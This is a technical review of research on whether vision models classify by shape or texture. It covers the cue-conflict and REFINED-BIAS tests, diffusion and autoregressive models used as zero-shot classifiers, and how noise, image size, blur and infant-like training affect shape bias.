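In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) removed texture and shape from images separately. To remove texture, they spread colours along edges but hardly across them, until the surfaces were smooth. To remove shape, they divided the image into 32 irregular cells and filled each with a random piece of the same image. A ResNet-101 correctly classified only 33% of the images without texture, but 85% of those without shape. Burgert and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in the closely related ResNet-50, although they cut their images into a similar number of pieces (36). The photographs and scoring rules also differed, so the studies are not directly comparable. Neither result alone settles whether such networks depend more on shape or on texture.

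### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues measured sensitivity with a test called REFINED-BIAS, which presents shapes and textures separately instead of merging them in one image. They define a texture as a pattern that repeats consistently in patches of different sizes, and a shape as a geometric structure that does not repeat. Shape includes both the outline and distinctive parts. For example, an iPod and a comic book are both rectangular but differ in their local structure.

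The test has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. The researchers collected 300 source pictures per class, extracted the relevant cue from each, and inspected the 6,000 results by eye. They chose classes that convolutional networks could also recognise. With all ImageNet labels available, the networks' top prediction was correct for 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures.

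The score uses the position of the correct label in the model's full ranking of labels. First place earns 1 point, second place 1/2, third place 1/3, and so on. The average over all shape images is the shape sensitivity, and the average over all texture images is the texture sensitivity. The shape preference is

shape sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

Suppose a model is given two shape images and ranks the correct label first for one and fourth for the other. Its shape sensitivity is (1 + 1/4) / 2 = 0.625. For two texture images, it ranks the correct label second and tenth, so its texture sensitivity is (1/2 + 1/10) / 2 = 0.3. Its shape preference is 0.625 / (0.625 + 0.3), or about 68%. If only first-place rankings counted, its shape sensitivity would be 0.5 and its texture sensitivity 0, giving a shape preference of 100%.

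To check that people can recognise the cues, the researchers asked 88 participants to name the shape or the texture in 100 images from each test. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Test | Agreement on shape | Agreement on texture |
|---|---|---|
| REFINED-BIAS | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Original cue-conflict images | 0.73 | 0.29 |

The low agreement on the original textures supports the complaint that many of them are hard to make out.

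On REFINED-BIAS, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 49%, so it used both cues about equally well. On the cue-conflict images, its texture bias was 77%. Kim and colleagues also compared 32 ResNet-50 models trained in different ways. Three were trained on images designed to teach shape, such as stylised photographs, and another three were trained to match altered views of the same picture. REFINED-BIAS showed a significant increase in shape preference for both groups (p = 0.018 and p = 0.009), while the cue-conflict test did not (p = 0.18 and p = 0.68). With three models per group, the lack of a significant increase on the cue-conflict test is only weak evidence against that test.

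The two tests also gave different results for adversarial training, which trains a network on images with tiny changes designed to fool it. The twelve networks trained this way had a clearly higher shape bias on the cue-conflict images, but no significant change in preference on REFINED-BIAS, and they were no more sensitive to either cue. Kim and colleagues see this as an advantage of their test, since adversarial training does not directly teach shape. Their argument is somewhat circular, because they judge the test by whether its results match prior expectations.

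Among the ResNet-50 models, those more sensitive to shape were more accurate on ImageNet, and so were those more sensitive to texture. Swin, a vision transformer that combines local details in stages, was more sensitive to shape than a plain vision transformer but had a lower shape bias on the cue-conflict test. All six OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models preferred shape on REFINED-BIAS, including the two OpenCLIP models that had no reliable preference on the cue-conflict images.

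REFINED-BIAS does not entirely replace the cue-conflict test, because the model never has to choose between shape and texture. Its shape preference measure compares how well a model recognises shape cues, such as hourglass outlines, and texture cues, such as strawberry surfaces, in separate images of different classes. It therefore indicates which kind of cue the model recognises better.

### New shapes and rearranged parts

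Tests with familiar categories can't show whether a model has a general tendency to group objects by shape or has only learned what particular things, such as cats, look like. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore combined 16 unfamiliar shapes with 16 photographed textures, and again tested whether a model's representation of an image was closer to that of the shape match or the texture match. This test is the most similar to the one used with children.

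Shape bias was lower with new objects than with familiar ones, and some models chose texture more often than shape when the shapes were large, possibly because larger shapes show more of the texture. When the shapes appeared in random positions, an untrained ResNet-50 was near chance, while the trained version chose shape more often. Ordinary training on labelled photographs had therefore taught the network something about shape that carried over to new objects. However, the method compares internal representations, which a model may use differently when producing its final answer.

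Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested whether models recognise the arrangement of an object's parts. They used a diffusion model to create pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square pieces form, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. Because the pieces are the same, a model cannot tell the animals apart by the pieces' local textures.

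The test has 72 pairs and nine animal categories. A model gets credit for a pair only if it recognises both animals, so random guessing would succeed on one pair in 81. Doshi and colleagues call the share of correct pairs the configural shape score. Networks that can use only small patches scored between 1% and 6%, so models probably cannot solve the task by inspecting the seams between pieces.

A ResNet-50 scored 17%. Of two vision transformers with the same design and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, the one trained on ImageNet labels scored 24% and the one trained to match images with text (SigLIP) scored 78%. The best models approached the level of people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds. In DINOv2, a high-scoring model, performance collapsed when the researchers prevented the middle layers from combining information across distant parts of the image.

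Training on stylised images and adversarial training both considerably raised networks' shape bias, but had little or no effect on the configural score. Across 86 models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64, even after Doshi and colleagues adjusted the shape bias for how accurately each model recognised shapes. A model can therefore ignore texture without recognising well how the parts of an object fit together.

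### What remains of the cue-conflict score

The main model comparisons in these studies do not include a text-to-image generator used as a classifier. Doshi and colleagues used one to make their images but did not test whether it could recognise them. A literature search found no scores for such generators on the newer measures in other papers either. In 2026, Chang Ortega and colleagues still used the original cue-conflict images in their study of models trained both to generate and to classify.

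It is therefore uncertain whether image generators are especially sensitive to shape or just less sensitive to texture. The textured backgrounds may also explain part of their lead over older classifiers. ResNet-50 is more than 70 points below the generators on the original images, but it reaches 66% with a white background, so no model could be more than 34 points ahead of it there.

The cue-conflict score is still useful for comparing models on identical images with identical labels. Heinert and colleagues ranked 43 classifiers by their own measure of shape bias, which uses separate images for each cue, and got nearly the same order as with the cue-conflict test (a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means the same order). They had tried several ways of removing shape, and this one agreed best with the cue-conflict test. With ordinary patch shuffling, the correlation was only 0.27. Accuracy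 on the images without texture, which involves no shuffling, had a correlation of 0.93 with the cue-conflict score. The score therefore ranks classifiers roughly by how well they recognise objects without their texture.

Doshi and colleagues also consider the cue-conflict test a valuable way to compare preferences, as long as nobody treats it as the only evidence of how well a model represents shape. The 50% line between "texture-biased" and "shape-biased" means much less, because changing the background can move the same network across it. Reporting the shape and texture answers separately takes no extra effort and would show whether a higher score comes from better recognition of shapes. Some researchers now add other tests. *The Shape of Events* (2026), for example, compares nine ResNet-34 models on cue-conflict images, on images with colour and texture removed, and on images with shuffled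 or rotated patches.

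## How an image generator is made to classify, and the shape bias it shows

A text-to-image generator does not output labels. To get a label from one, researchers give it an image and test which of several texts fits the image best. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023) and *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) presented nearly the same method for diffusion models at about the same time. Jaini and colleagues then applied Clark and Jaini's version to the cue-conflict images.

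### From Bayes' rule to a denoising error

With equally common labels, a generative classifier only has to find the label under which the image is most probable. In practice it compares the logarithms of the probabilities, which are easier to compute:

predicted label = the y with the highest log p(x | y)

A diffusion model does not supply this number directly. During training, the network receives an image mixed with random noise, together with a caption, and learns to recover the clean image. The noise level t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost nothing but noise). The noisy image is

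x_t = a_t × x + b_t × ε

where x is the clean image and ε is the noise. As t rises, a_t shrinks and b_t grows. An exact value for p(x | y) would require adding up every sequence of noisy images that could end in x, which is impossible in practice.

There is, however, a lower bound. The value of log p(x | y) is at least as high as the negative sum of three losses. One of them concerns the fully noised image, another the final step back to the clean image, and the third, the diffusion loss, all the noise levels. Clark and Jaini keep only the diffusion loss, because the developers of Imagen and Stable Diffusion trained their models with that loss alone:

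diffusion loss(x, y) = average over t and ε of w_t × ‖x − x̂(x_t, y, t)‖²

Here x̂ is the network's prediction of the clean image, given the noisy image, the text for label y and the noise level. The double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squared differences between prediction and image, and w_t is a weight for each noise level. The classifier picks the label with the lowest loss:

predicted label ≈ the y with the lowest diffusion loss(x, y)

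The idea is that text that matches the image helps the network remove the noise. If a dog is barely visible in the noisy image, the word "dog" makes its ears and legs easier to predict than the word "clock" does.

This is only an approximation to Bayes' rule. The gap between the bound and the true value can differ from label to label, so the label with the best bound need not be the most probable one. The weights are a further departure. In the strict bound, they follow from how the noise increases with t, but Clark and Jaini found that other weights made a better classifier. They settled on

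w_t = exp(−7t)

which falls from 1 at t = 0 to about 0.001 at t = 1. To find it, they first learned weights for 20 ranges of noise from the labelled photographs of CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. They then looked for a simple function of similar form. They used no other labelled images, so they did not tune the weights to the cue-conflict test. (An appendix to their paper gives exp(−6t), but Jaini and colleagues also state exp(−7t).)

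Li and colleagues instead measure how well the network predicts the noise, and give all noise levels equal weight. The two kinds of error are closely related. Since x_t is known, any mistake about the noise implies a mistake about the image:

‖ε − ε̂‖² = (a_t² / b_t²) × ‖x − x̂‖²

Equal weights on the noise errors therefore amount to weights of a_t² / b_t² on the image errors, which are very large when there is little noise. Clark and Jaini compared these and other weights on Caltech101, a collection of about 100 kinds of object:

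| Weights on the image error | Imagen | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Those of the strict lower bound | 62.0% | 71.9% |
| a_t² / b_t² (equal weights on the noise error) | 56.1% | 71.4% |
| Hand-chosen exponential | 68.9% | 73.0% |
| Learned from labelled images | 70.2% | 73.1% |

The weights hardly affect Stable Diffusion's accuracy, but they change Imagen's by up to 14 points, so any classification result for Imagen depends on the weights used. Neither Clark and Jaini nor Jaini and colleagues report how the shape bias changes with other weights.

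### The algorithm

Clark and Jaini's procedure for one image has six steps:

1. Turn each label into a text, such as "A bad photo of a dog".
2. Draw a noise level t at random between 0 and 1, and add noise of that strength to the image.
3. For each label still in the running, let the network predict the clean image from this noisy image and the label's text.
4. Compute the squared error of each prediction, multiply it by exp(−7t), and add the result to the label's list of scores.
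5. Return to step 2. Once every label has at least 20 scores, drop those that are clearly worse than the current best.
6. Stop when one label remains, or after 2,000 rounds, and answer with the label that has the lowest average score.

Each prediction in step 3 takes a single pass through the network, so the model never generates a complete image. The error is measured in pixels for Imagen and in the compressed code for Stable Diffusion.

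Every label is tested on the same noisy image in each round, which greatly reduces the computation needed. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog, and the texts "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed", another white breed. The error for either text varied widely from one draw of noise to the next, but the difference between the two errors, which is all that classification needs, was much more stable. Clark and Jaini found that sharing the noise cut the number of predictions in their test by a factor of about 100, and that dropping unlikely labels early cut it by another factor of 8 to 10. For step 5 they used a paired t-test, a standard test of whether two lists of matched numbers differ reliably, with a cut-off of p = 0.002.

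An invented example shows how much the result can depend on the weights. The classifier scores two labels for a picture of a dog with the texture of clocks, using two rounds at t = 0.1 and t = 0.5. The weights are exp(−0.7) = 0.497 for the first round and exp(−3.5) = 0.030 for the second.

| Text | Error at t = 0.1 | Error at t = 0.5 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights exp(−7t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
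| "dog" | 0.018 | 0.30 | 0.159 | 0.0090 |
| "clock" | 0.024 | 0.27 | 0.147 | 0.0100 |

With equal weights, "clock", the texture answer, has the lowest average error. Errors at high noise are much larger for every label, so they contribute most to the average. The exponential weights count the error at t = 0.1 about 16 times as heavily as the one at t = 0.5, which changes the answer to "dog", the shape answer, without any change to the model. With different errors, the same weights could instead turn a shape answer into a texture answer, so the example does not explain why the real models give shape answers.

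Used as classifiers on normal photographs from ImageNet, with 1,000 possible labels, Imagen was right 62.7% of the time and Stable Diffusion 61.9%. CLIP reached 63.4% when Clark and Jaini first shrank the photographs to Imagen's input size, and 75.1% when they did not.

### Autoregressive models

Parti, the third generator, needs no lower bound. It converts the image into a sequence of tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of codes for small pieces of an image, and predicts each token from the text and the tokens before it. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the individual probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

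log p(x | y) = Σ log p(x_n | x_1, ..., x_(n−1), y)

Suppose an image has only three tokens. Given the text "dog", the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and given "clock", 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The products are 0.010 and 0.008, so the image is classified as "dog". Because the full image is already available, one pass through the network gives all the token probabilities for a label.

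This greatly affects how much computation is needed. Classifying the 1,280 cue-conflict images with 16 labels takes 1,280 passes with an ordinary classifier and 1,280 × 16 = 20,480 with an autoregressive model. A diffusion model with 100 draws of noise per label would need about two million, unless it dropped labels early. Even with early elimination, Li and colleagues needed 18 seconds on a graphics card to identify the breed in one pet photograph, and about 1,000 seconds to classify one ImageNet photograph. Clark and Jaini present the method as a way to measure what a generator has learned, not as a practical classifier.

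Parti computes exact probabilities only for token sequences, and many sequences can represent practically the same picture. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) demonstrated this with a newer autoregressive model that generates images from coarse to fine. Adding a tiny amount of noise to an image's internal code left the picture almost identical, but changed 69% of its tokens and noticeably shifted its estimated probability. Averaging over several slightly altered copies made the classifier more accurate. With averaging, early elimination and some further training, the model came within one percentage point of a diffusion classifier's accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes, using 1/89 of the computation.

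An autoregressive model's accuracy as a classifier also depends on the order in which it predicts an image's tokens. In *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026) trained two versions of one model on ImageNet. One always predicted the tokens row by row, and the other learned to predict them in any order. The row-by-row version classified 70.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The any-order version classified 67.0% correctly with a single random order, and 76.9% when its results were averaged over 20 orders. The researchers also mapped which tokens favoured the correct label over a wrong one. With a single order, the maps showed isolated parts of the object, and with 20 orders they showed its whole form more clearly. These maps cover only a few example images, but they suggest that an autoregressive classifier may use shape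 differently depending on how researchers query it. Jaini and colleagues queried Parti with one pass per label.

### Why the method failed for Muse

Jaini and colleagues also tried Muse, which, like Parti, works with tokens, but fills in masked parts of an image instead of predicting one token after another. They had Muse reconstruct the test image with each label's text and chose the label whose reconstruction was closest to the original. Muse performed at about chance level even on clean, ordinary photographs.

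One example is a bottle with the texture of a bear. When prompted with "bottle", Muse produced an image that differed from the original, as expected from a model that redraws the object. When prompted with "airplane", it apparently could not produce anything realistic and returned something very close to the original. The distance from the original was therefore smallest for "airplane", so the image was classified as an airplane.

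The failure shows that a reconstruction's closeness to the original is not enough by itself to classify an image. For a diffusion model, the error in removing a known amount of noise is part of a bound on the image's probability. The distance between a finished reconstruction and the original has no such link to probability, and a model can reduce it by ignoring the text. Jaini and colleagues say another way of getting labels from Muse might well work.

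A milder version of this problem affects Imagen, which has a base model that generates 64 × 64 pixel images and two models that enlarge them. The enlarging models receive the small image as well as the text, so they can remove noise well whatever the text is. When Clark and Jaini used the first enlarging model as a classifier, its accuracy on ImageNet was 16.1%. They therefore used only the base model, as did Jaini and colleagues.

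### The scores

Jaini and colleagues tested the three generators on the cue-conflict images and compared them with human data, 52 discriminative models from the model-vs-human benchmark, three versions of ViT-22B, and CLIP. Clark and Jaini had earlier reported a simpler measure, the share of all images for which a model names the shape. The table combines both sets of results. It includes ViT-22B and CLIP for comparison, with CLIP given a single text per label, as the generators were.

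| Observer | Image size in pixels | Shape bias | Shape named, share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 64 × 64 | 99% | 84.4% |
| Stable Diffusion | 512 × 512 | 93% | 72.5% |
| Parti | 256 × 256 | 92% | – |
| ViT-22B | 384 × 384 | 87% | 68.7% |
| CLIP | 224 × 224 | 80% | 51.6% |
| People | – | 96% (individuals 92–99%) | – |

Only the generators, and none of the discriminative models, have a shape bias that reaches the range of individual human observers. Imagen matches or exceeds the human shape bias in nearly all of the 16 categories, but its overall 99% is no closer to the human average of 96% than Stable Diffusion's 93%. The one-point gap between Stable Diffusion and Parti means very little, because if a model names the shape or the texture category in 1,000 images, one point corresponds to ten images.

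The last column shows that Imagen's answer matches the shape in more than four out of five images, so its 99% is based on most of the images. If both papers used the same images and labels, the two columns together imply that Imagen's answer matched the texture in about 1% of the images and neither cue in about 15%. For CLIP, the figures would be about 13% and 35%. Imagen's lead over CLIP would then come from both fewer texture answers and fewer answers that match neither cue.

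The images may not have been the same. Clark and Jaini also list 79% for a supervised ResNet-50, counting an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's top five. Geirhos and colleagues gave the same figure for a ResNet-50 trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet, so it may not come from cue-conflict images. Either way, it is not comparable with the other numbers, which count only the first answer.

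Imagen had the highest shape bias, but it was slightly worse than CLIP at telling plain shapes apart. Clark and Jaini tested the models on computer-generated scenes with two simple objects, where the task was to decide, for example, whether the picture contained a sphere or a cylinder. Imagen was right 85% of the time, and Stable Diffusion and CLIP were right 91% of the time; guessing would give 50%. Imagen mostly confused cylinders with cubes when the objects were small, and its low resolution may have contributed. These results fit the distinction between preferring a cue and being sensitive to it.

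### Limits of the comparison

Both papers acknowledge that the models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Imagen's base model has two billion parameters and was trained on about 860 million captioned images, some from Google's internal collections. Stable Diffusion has 890 million parameters and was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web images. The version of Parti used has three billion parameters. CLIP is the smallest, with about 400 million parameters, but it processed more than twice as many images in training as Imagen, counting repeats.

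The generators also use different text encoders. Imagen uses T5, which was trained on text alone, while Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder. Jaini and colleagues list these encoders as a possible confounder, along with model size, training data and resolution. Resolution is an obvious concern because the most shape-biased model received by far the smallest images, and shrinking an image removes fine detail, much as low-pass filtering does. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) examines how such filtering affects the match between models and people.

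The scores therefore show that three quite different generators mostly classify by shape when this method is used, but the reason could be the data or the input size rather than generative classification.

The evidence is also old for this field. A literature search found no cue-conflict score for a more recent text-to-image generator, or for any video generator. Such scores may exist, but researchers still cite the figures from Jaini and colleagues. More recent work on generative classifiers addresses other questions. Chen and colleagues say it is unclear whether properties found in diffusion classifiers carry over to other generative classifiers, and they describe the existing results for autoregressive image models as preliminary.

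Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) write in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* that the way these classifiers reach a decision is still poorly understood. They tested whether a classifier links an attribute to the right object, how the size and order of objects affect it, and how much it depends on the background. They found that diffusion classifiers have a different pattern of biases from models such as CLIP.

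### Labels and drawings

A generator with a high shape bias may still draw objects in the wrong shape. To classify, the model only has to identify which of a few texts best fits an existing picture. When a diffusion model draws, it starts from pure noise and has to form the outline over many steps, guided only by the text.

Generators also usually work differently when drawing than when classifying. When drawing, they commonly use classifier-free guidance, which compares the model's predictions with and without the text and exaggerates the difference, so that the picture follows the text more closely. Li and colleagues, and later Chen and colleagues, found that guidance makes generative classifiers less accurate. Chen and colleagues suspect that it favours a limited set of attractive pictures and distorts the model's estimates for the rest.

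Titikhsha, Kulkarni and Muthaiah (2025) write in *Human-Aligned Generative Perception* that text-to-image diffusion models produce detailed textures but often fail to keep to a strict geometry, especially when it conflicts with the style that the text implies. One of their test cases is an Eames chair in pink metal, where the model has to keep the form of a well-known furniture design while giving it an unusual material.

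*Human-Aligned Generative Perception* describes steering an image generator with a small additional network trained on human judgements of how similar objects are. The network's feedback adjusts the unfinished picture as the generator draws it. The paper reports that, across Stable Diffusion and two newer generators, the results matched the intended content about 80% better than without guidance. One of the newer models, SiT, tended to drift back to its original course as soon as the guidance stopped. Ordinary image classifiers are poor guides. According to the paper, their texture bias explains why early attempts to steer diffusion models with them often added fine-grained artefacts instead of changing the geometry.

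When Stable Diffusion gives a cue-conflict image either its shape label or its texture label, it chooses shape 93% of the time, yet it needs outside help to draw a chair with the right geometry in an unusual material. These findings are compatible because drawing a particular chair requires accurate curves and proportions, while labelling a picture "chair" rather than "elephant" requires only enough information about form to separate 16 categories. People, too, can recognise a bicycle easily and still draw its frame incorrectly.

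The two abilities are related, however. Jaini and colleagues found that all three generators were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects, and that they also struggled to draw an upside-down dog. Clark and Jaini noticed a similar parallel in Imagen, which is better than Stable Diffusion at drawing legible text and was also far better at recognising handwritten digits (79.2% against 19.1%) and house numbers (62.7% against 13.4%). Part of that gap probably comes from image size, since these datasets contain only small pictures and Stable Diffusion was trained on large ones. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 61.9% to 34.6% when Clark and Jaini shrank the photographs to 64 × 64 pixels, and to 15.5% at 32 × 32.

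## Noise, blur and image size as causes of shape bias

Imagen takes a small input, 64 pixels on each side, and both diffusion models add noise to an image before classifying it. The small size and the noise both remove fine detail, including much of an object's texture. A classifier that lacks texture information must rely on shape, whether it is generative or discriminative.

Jaini and colleagues suggested that diffusion models have a shape bias because learning to remove noise leads them to rely on low spatial frequencies. They had noticed that the models' reconstructions of cue-conflict images usually lacked the texture. Imagen also matched people on blurred photographs but did much worse than people on high-pass filtered ones, which keep only the fine detail.

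### Why noise hides fine detail first

In natural images, fine patterns have less contrast than coarse ones. Average amplitude is roughly proportional to 1/f and power to 1/f², where f is the frequency, the number of cycles of light and dark across the image. A pattern with 40 cycles therefore has about a quarter of the amplitude and a sixteenth of the power of one with 10. Diffusion models normally use white noise, which has the same power at every frequency.

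The noisy image is a_t × x + b_t × ε, where x is the clean image and ε the noise. At frequency f, the ratio of image power to noise power is

ratio(f) = (a_t² / b_t²) × C / f²

where C depends on the contrast of the photograph. The two are equally strong at

f* = (a_t / b_t) × √C

Suppose f* is 40 cycles. The image then has 16 times the power of the noise at 10 cycles, but only a quarter of its power at 80 cycles. If a_t / b_t halves, f* drops to 20 cycles. As the noise increases, an animal's individual hairs disappear first, then the pattern of its fur, then its ears and legs, and finally the overall layout of the image.

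This order depends on the noise. In *Shaping Inductive Bias in Diffusion Models Through Frequency-Based Noise Control*, Jiralerspong, Earnshaw and colleagues (2025) varied the balance of high- and low-frequency noise. High-frequency noise mainly removed sharpness and texture, while low-frequency noise mainly affected general shapes. The researchers then trained diffusion models on small photographs whose high frequencies they had corrupted, leaving most of the usable information in the low frequencies. The models trained with more low-frequency noise learned these photographs better. The researchers think this is because a denoising model has to learn whatever the noise erases.

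A discriminative classifier trained on noisy photographs can ignore texture, because it only has to output a label. A generator has to restore the texture, so it must learn a great deal about it. The hypothesis that training on noise causes a generator's shape bias therefore holds only if texture contributes little when the generator compares labels, even though the generator can draw it well.

### A classifier trained on noisy images

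Jaini and colleagues first compared accuracy on blurred images with shape bias across 60 models. The correlation was 0.59, so the two measures share about a third of their variance. They note that this is not evidence of a causal link. Models with larger and more varied training sets, for example, may score higher on both.

They then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with diffusion-style noise. They added a random amount of noise to each photograph and reduced the photograph's own contrast more when the noise was stronger. Half of the training images had noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.71, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Because this made the task much harder, they trained the network for 300 passes through the data instead of the usual 90.

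| Model | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training | 57% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78% | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |

Adding noise in training alone raised the shape bias by 36 points without reducing accuracy. Some of this increase may come from the longer training rather than the noise.

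Adding noise during testing raised the ResNet-50's shape bias by another 21 points, but made the network less accurate and its errors less like human errors. Imagen also classifies noisy images, yet it does much better on both measures. This may be partly because a diffusion classifier averages its scores over many noisy copies of each image, which the ResNet-50 probably did not do. Noise alone can therefore make a discriminative network choose mostly by shape, but it does not reproduce Imagen's accuracy or its similarity to human errors.

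Jaini and colleagues compare the 78% with the 62% that Hermann and colleagues reached by combining several changes to training. However, the 62% network classified clean images, so it is fairer to compare it with the 57%. Jaini and colleagues conclude that diffusion-style training is a crucial factor, but add that generative training, the data and the language model might also matter. Their experiment shows that noise can have a large effect on a ResNet-50, but it is weaker evidence that noise had the same effect in Imagen.

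### Which frequencies people and networks use

Another way to study the role of fine detail is to find out which frequencies an observer needs. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) asked 14 people and 76 networks to sort grey, low-contrast ImageNet photographs into 16 categories. They added noise to the photographs in one of seven frequency bands at a time. Each band was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest.

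If a little noise in a band prevents recognition, the observer depends on that band. For each band, the researchers measured how much noise lowered accuracy to 50%, then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results. This curve describes the observer's "channel", which has a centre, a width and a peak sensitivity to noise.

The human channel was one octave wide, as in earlier experiments with letters and stripes. The networks' channels were two to four times as wide, so noise at frequencies people do not use still disrupted the networks. Together, the three properties of the channel accounted for 51% of the variance in the networks' shape bias.

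This links frequency use to shape bias, but a more human-like channel does not always go with more human-like choices. Adversarial training raises shape bias on the cue-conflict test, yet it made the networks' channels even wider.

People also don't need coarse images to judge by shape. Their channel was typically centred between 28 and 56 cycles per image. An image 64 pixels wide can show at most 32 cycles, because each cycle needs at least one light and one dark pixel. Imagen therefore never receives much of the detail that people relied on in this experiment.

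### Blurring the input of a discriminative model

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* tests whether Imagen's small input size could explain its scores. It removes fine detail from the test images given to OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a discriminative model, without retraining the model. One version of the test shrinks each image to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarges it again, to imitate what happens in Imagen. Another applies a Gaussian blur. The paper compares the model's answers with those of people who had seen the unfiltered images.

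| Observer | Shape bias | Error consistency | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 96% | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, unfiltered images | 60% | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 91% | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blur of 2.5 pixels | 96% | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 95% | 0.38 | 0.73 |

Shrinking the images closed 31 points of the 39-point gap in shape bias between OpenCLIP and Imagen. Blurring them closed 36 points but also removed more detail. A 64-pixel image can still show a pattern that repeats 28 times across its width, but a blur of 2.5 pixels in a 224-pixel image leaves only about 15% of that pattern's contrast.

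Stronger filtering always raised the shape bias, but error consistency peaked and then fell. Almost all the other models behaved similarly. Without any extra training, a standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80% with a blur of 3 pixels, slightly higher than that of the noise-trained ResNet-50.

When the researchers removed the low frequencies instead, accuracy dropped drastically and error consistency was low. They then used optimisation to find the filter that best reproduced the human pattern of right and wrong answers. The optimisation could favour any frequencies, and the resulting filter mostly passes low ones. Its error consistency of 0.38 is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers fitted and tested the filter on the same images.

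Part of the gain in error consistency may come from the loss of accuracy. Two observers with very different accuracies cannot agree closely on which images they get right, and the blur lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 0.78 to the human average of 0.72. But the change in accuracy does not explain OpenCLIP's lead over Imagen, because Imagen's accuracy was already 0.71.

Blur might make a model's errors more human because the eye's optics and early visual processing also weaken fine detail, especially when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds, as in the experiments that supplied the human data. The contrast sensitivity function describes this loss by specifying how faint a pattern of each frequency can be before people stop seeing it. The Gaussian blur that best fits this function at 200 milliseconds is about 2.5 pixels wide, which is also the width that gave the highest error consistency.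 Filtering images with the function itself gave an error consistency of 0.365. A network that receives the sharp image may therefore use detail that the participants could not see. Subramanian and colleagues gave their participants unlimited time, which may be why those participants used finer detail.

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* concludes that resizing, rather than the generative objective, explains Imagen's human-like results. But the experiment shows only that losing fine detail can bring a discriminative model close to Imagen's shape bias, not that resizing caused Imagen's own bias. The direct test would be to give Imagen larger images and see whether its shape bias falls, but its base model only works at 64 × 64 pixels. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite the result more cautiously, as evidence that filtering can partly reproduce the generators' advantage.

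The size of the gap also depends on the wording of the labels. OpenCLIP had 80 texts per label in this experiment, whereas Imagen had one. The original CLIP, with one text per label, already has a shape bias of 80%.

### Removing detail during training

Filtering the test images leaves the model unchanged. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) instead altered the training images and tested on sharp ones, so any increase in shape bias had to come from what the network had learned.

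Infants initially see blurred, pale and low-contrast images. Lu and colleagues compiled measurements of how human vision develops from birth to age 25, and altered the training images to match. They first trained a ResNet-50 on images with strong blur, hardly any colour and no faint detail, then eased all three limits as training went on.

On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories, a network with ordinary training had a shape bias of 34%. Three versions of the developmental training reached 70%, 83% and 90%. The 70% version was more accurate than the ordinary network (65.0% versus 63.0%), and the 83% version was about four points less accurate.

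The researchers also trained networks with only some of the changes, using the recipe of the middle version:

| Simulated development | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Blur | 41% |
| Blur and colour | 44% |
| Contrast sensitivity | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

Each figure comes from a single network, so the difference between 41% and 44% means little. The difference between blur and contrast sensitivity is much larger, which is a problem for any explanation based on blur alone.

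To simulate poor contrast sensitivity, Lu and colleagues split each image into its frequency components and deleted every component with less power than a threshold:

threshold = P_max × β × (1 − C) / max(t / λ, 1)

P_max is the power of the strongest component, C is the contrast sensitivity at the simulated age (from 0 to 1), and t is that age in months. The constants β and λ set the initial threshold and how quickly it falls. With β = 0.0001 and λ = 100, if C is 0.3 at ten months, the network loses every component with less than 0.00007 of the maximum power. If C is 0.9 at 200 months, the threshold is 14 times lower, at 0.000005 of the maximum power.

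Unlike blur, which removes high frequencies regardless of their strength, this threshold removes weak components at any frequency. It can therefore remove a faint texture even if the texture is coarse, and it can leave strong edges with some of their sharpness. Lu and colleagues argue that the strong low-frequency components mainly carry an object's overall structure, while the weak ones contribute little beyond uniform texture.

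White noise is more like the threshold than like blur, because it hides whichever components are weaker than the noise. This may be why training with noise raised the shape bias of Jaini and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 21% to 57%, while blur raised that of Lu and colleagues' ResNet-50 only from 34% to 41%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different photographs and lengths of training.

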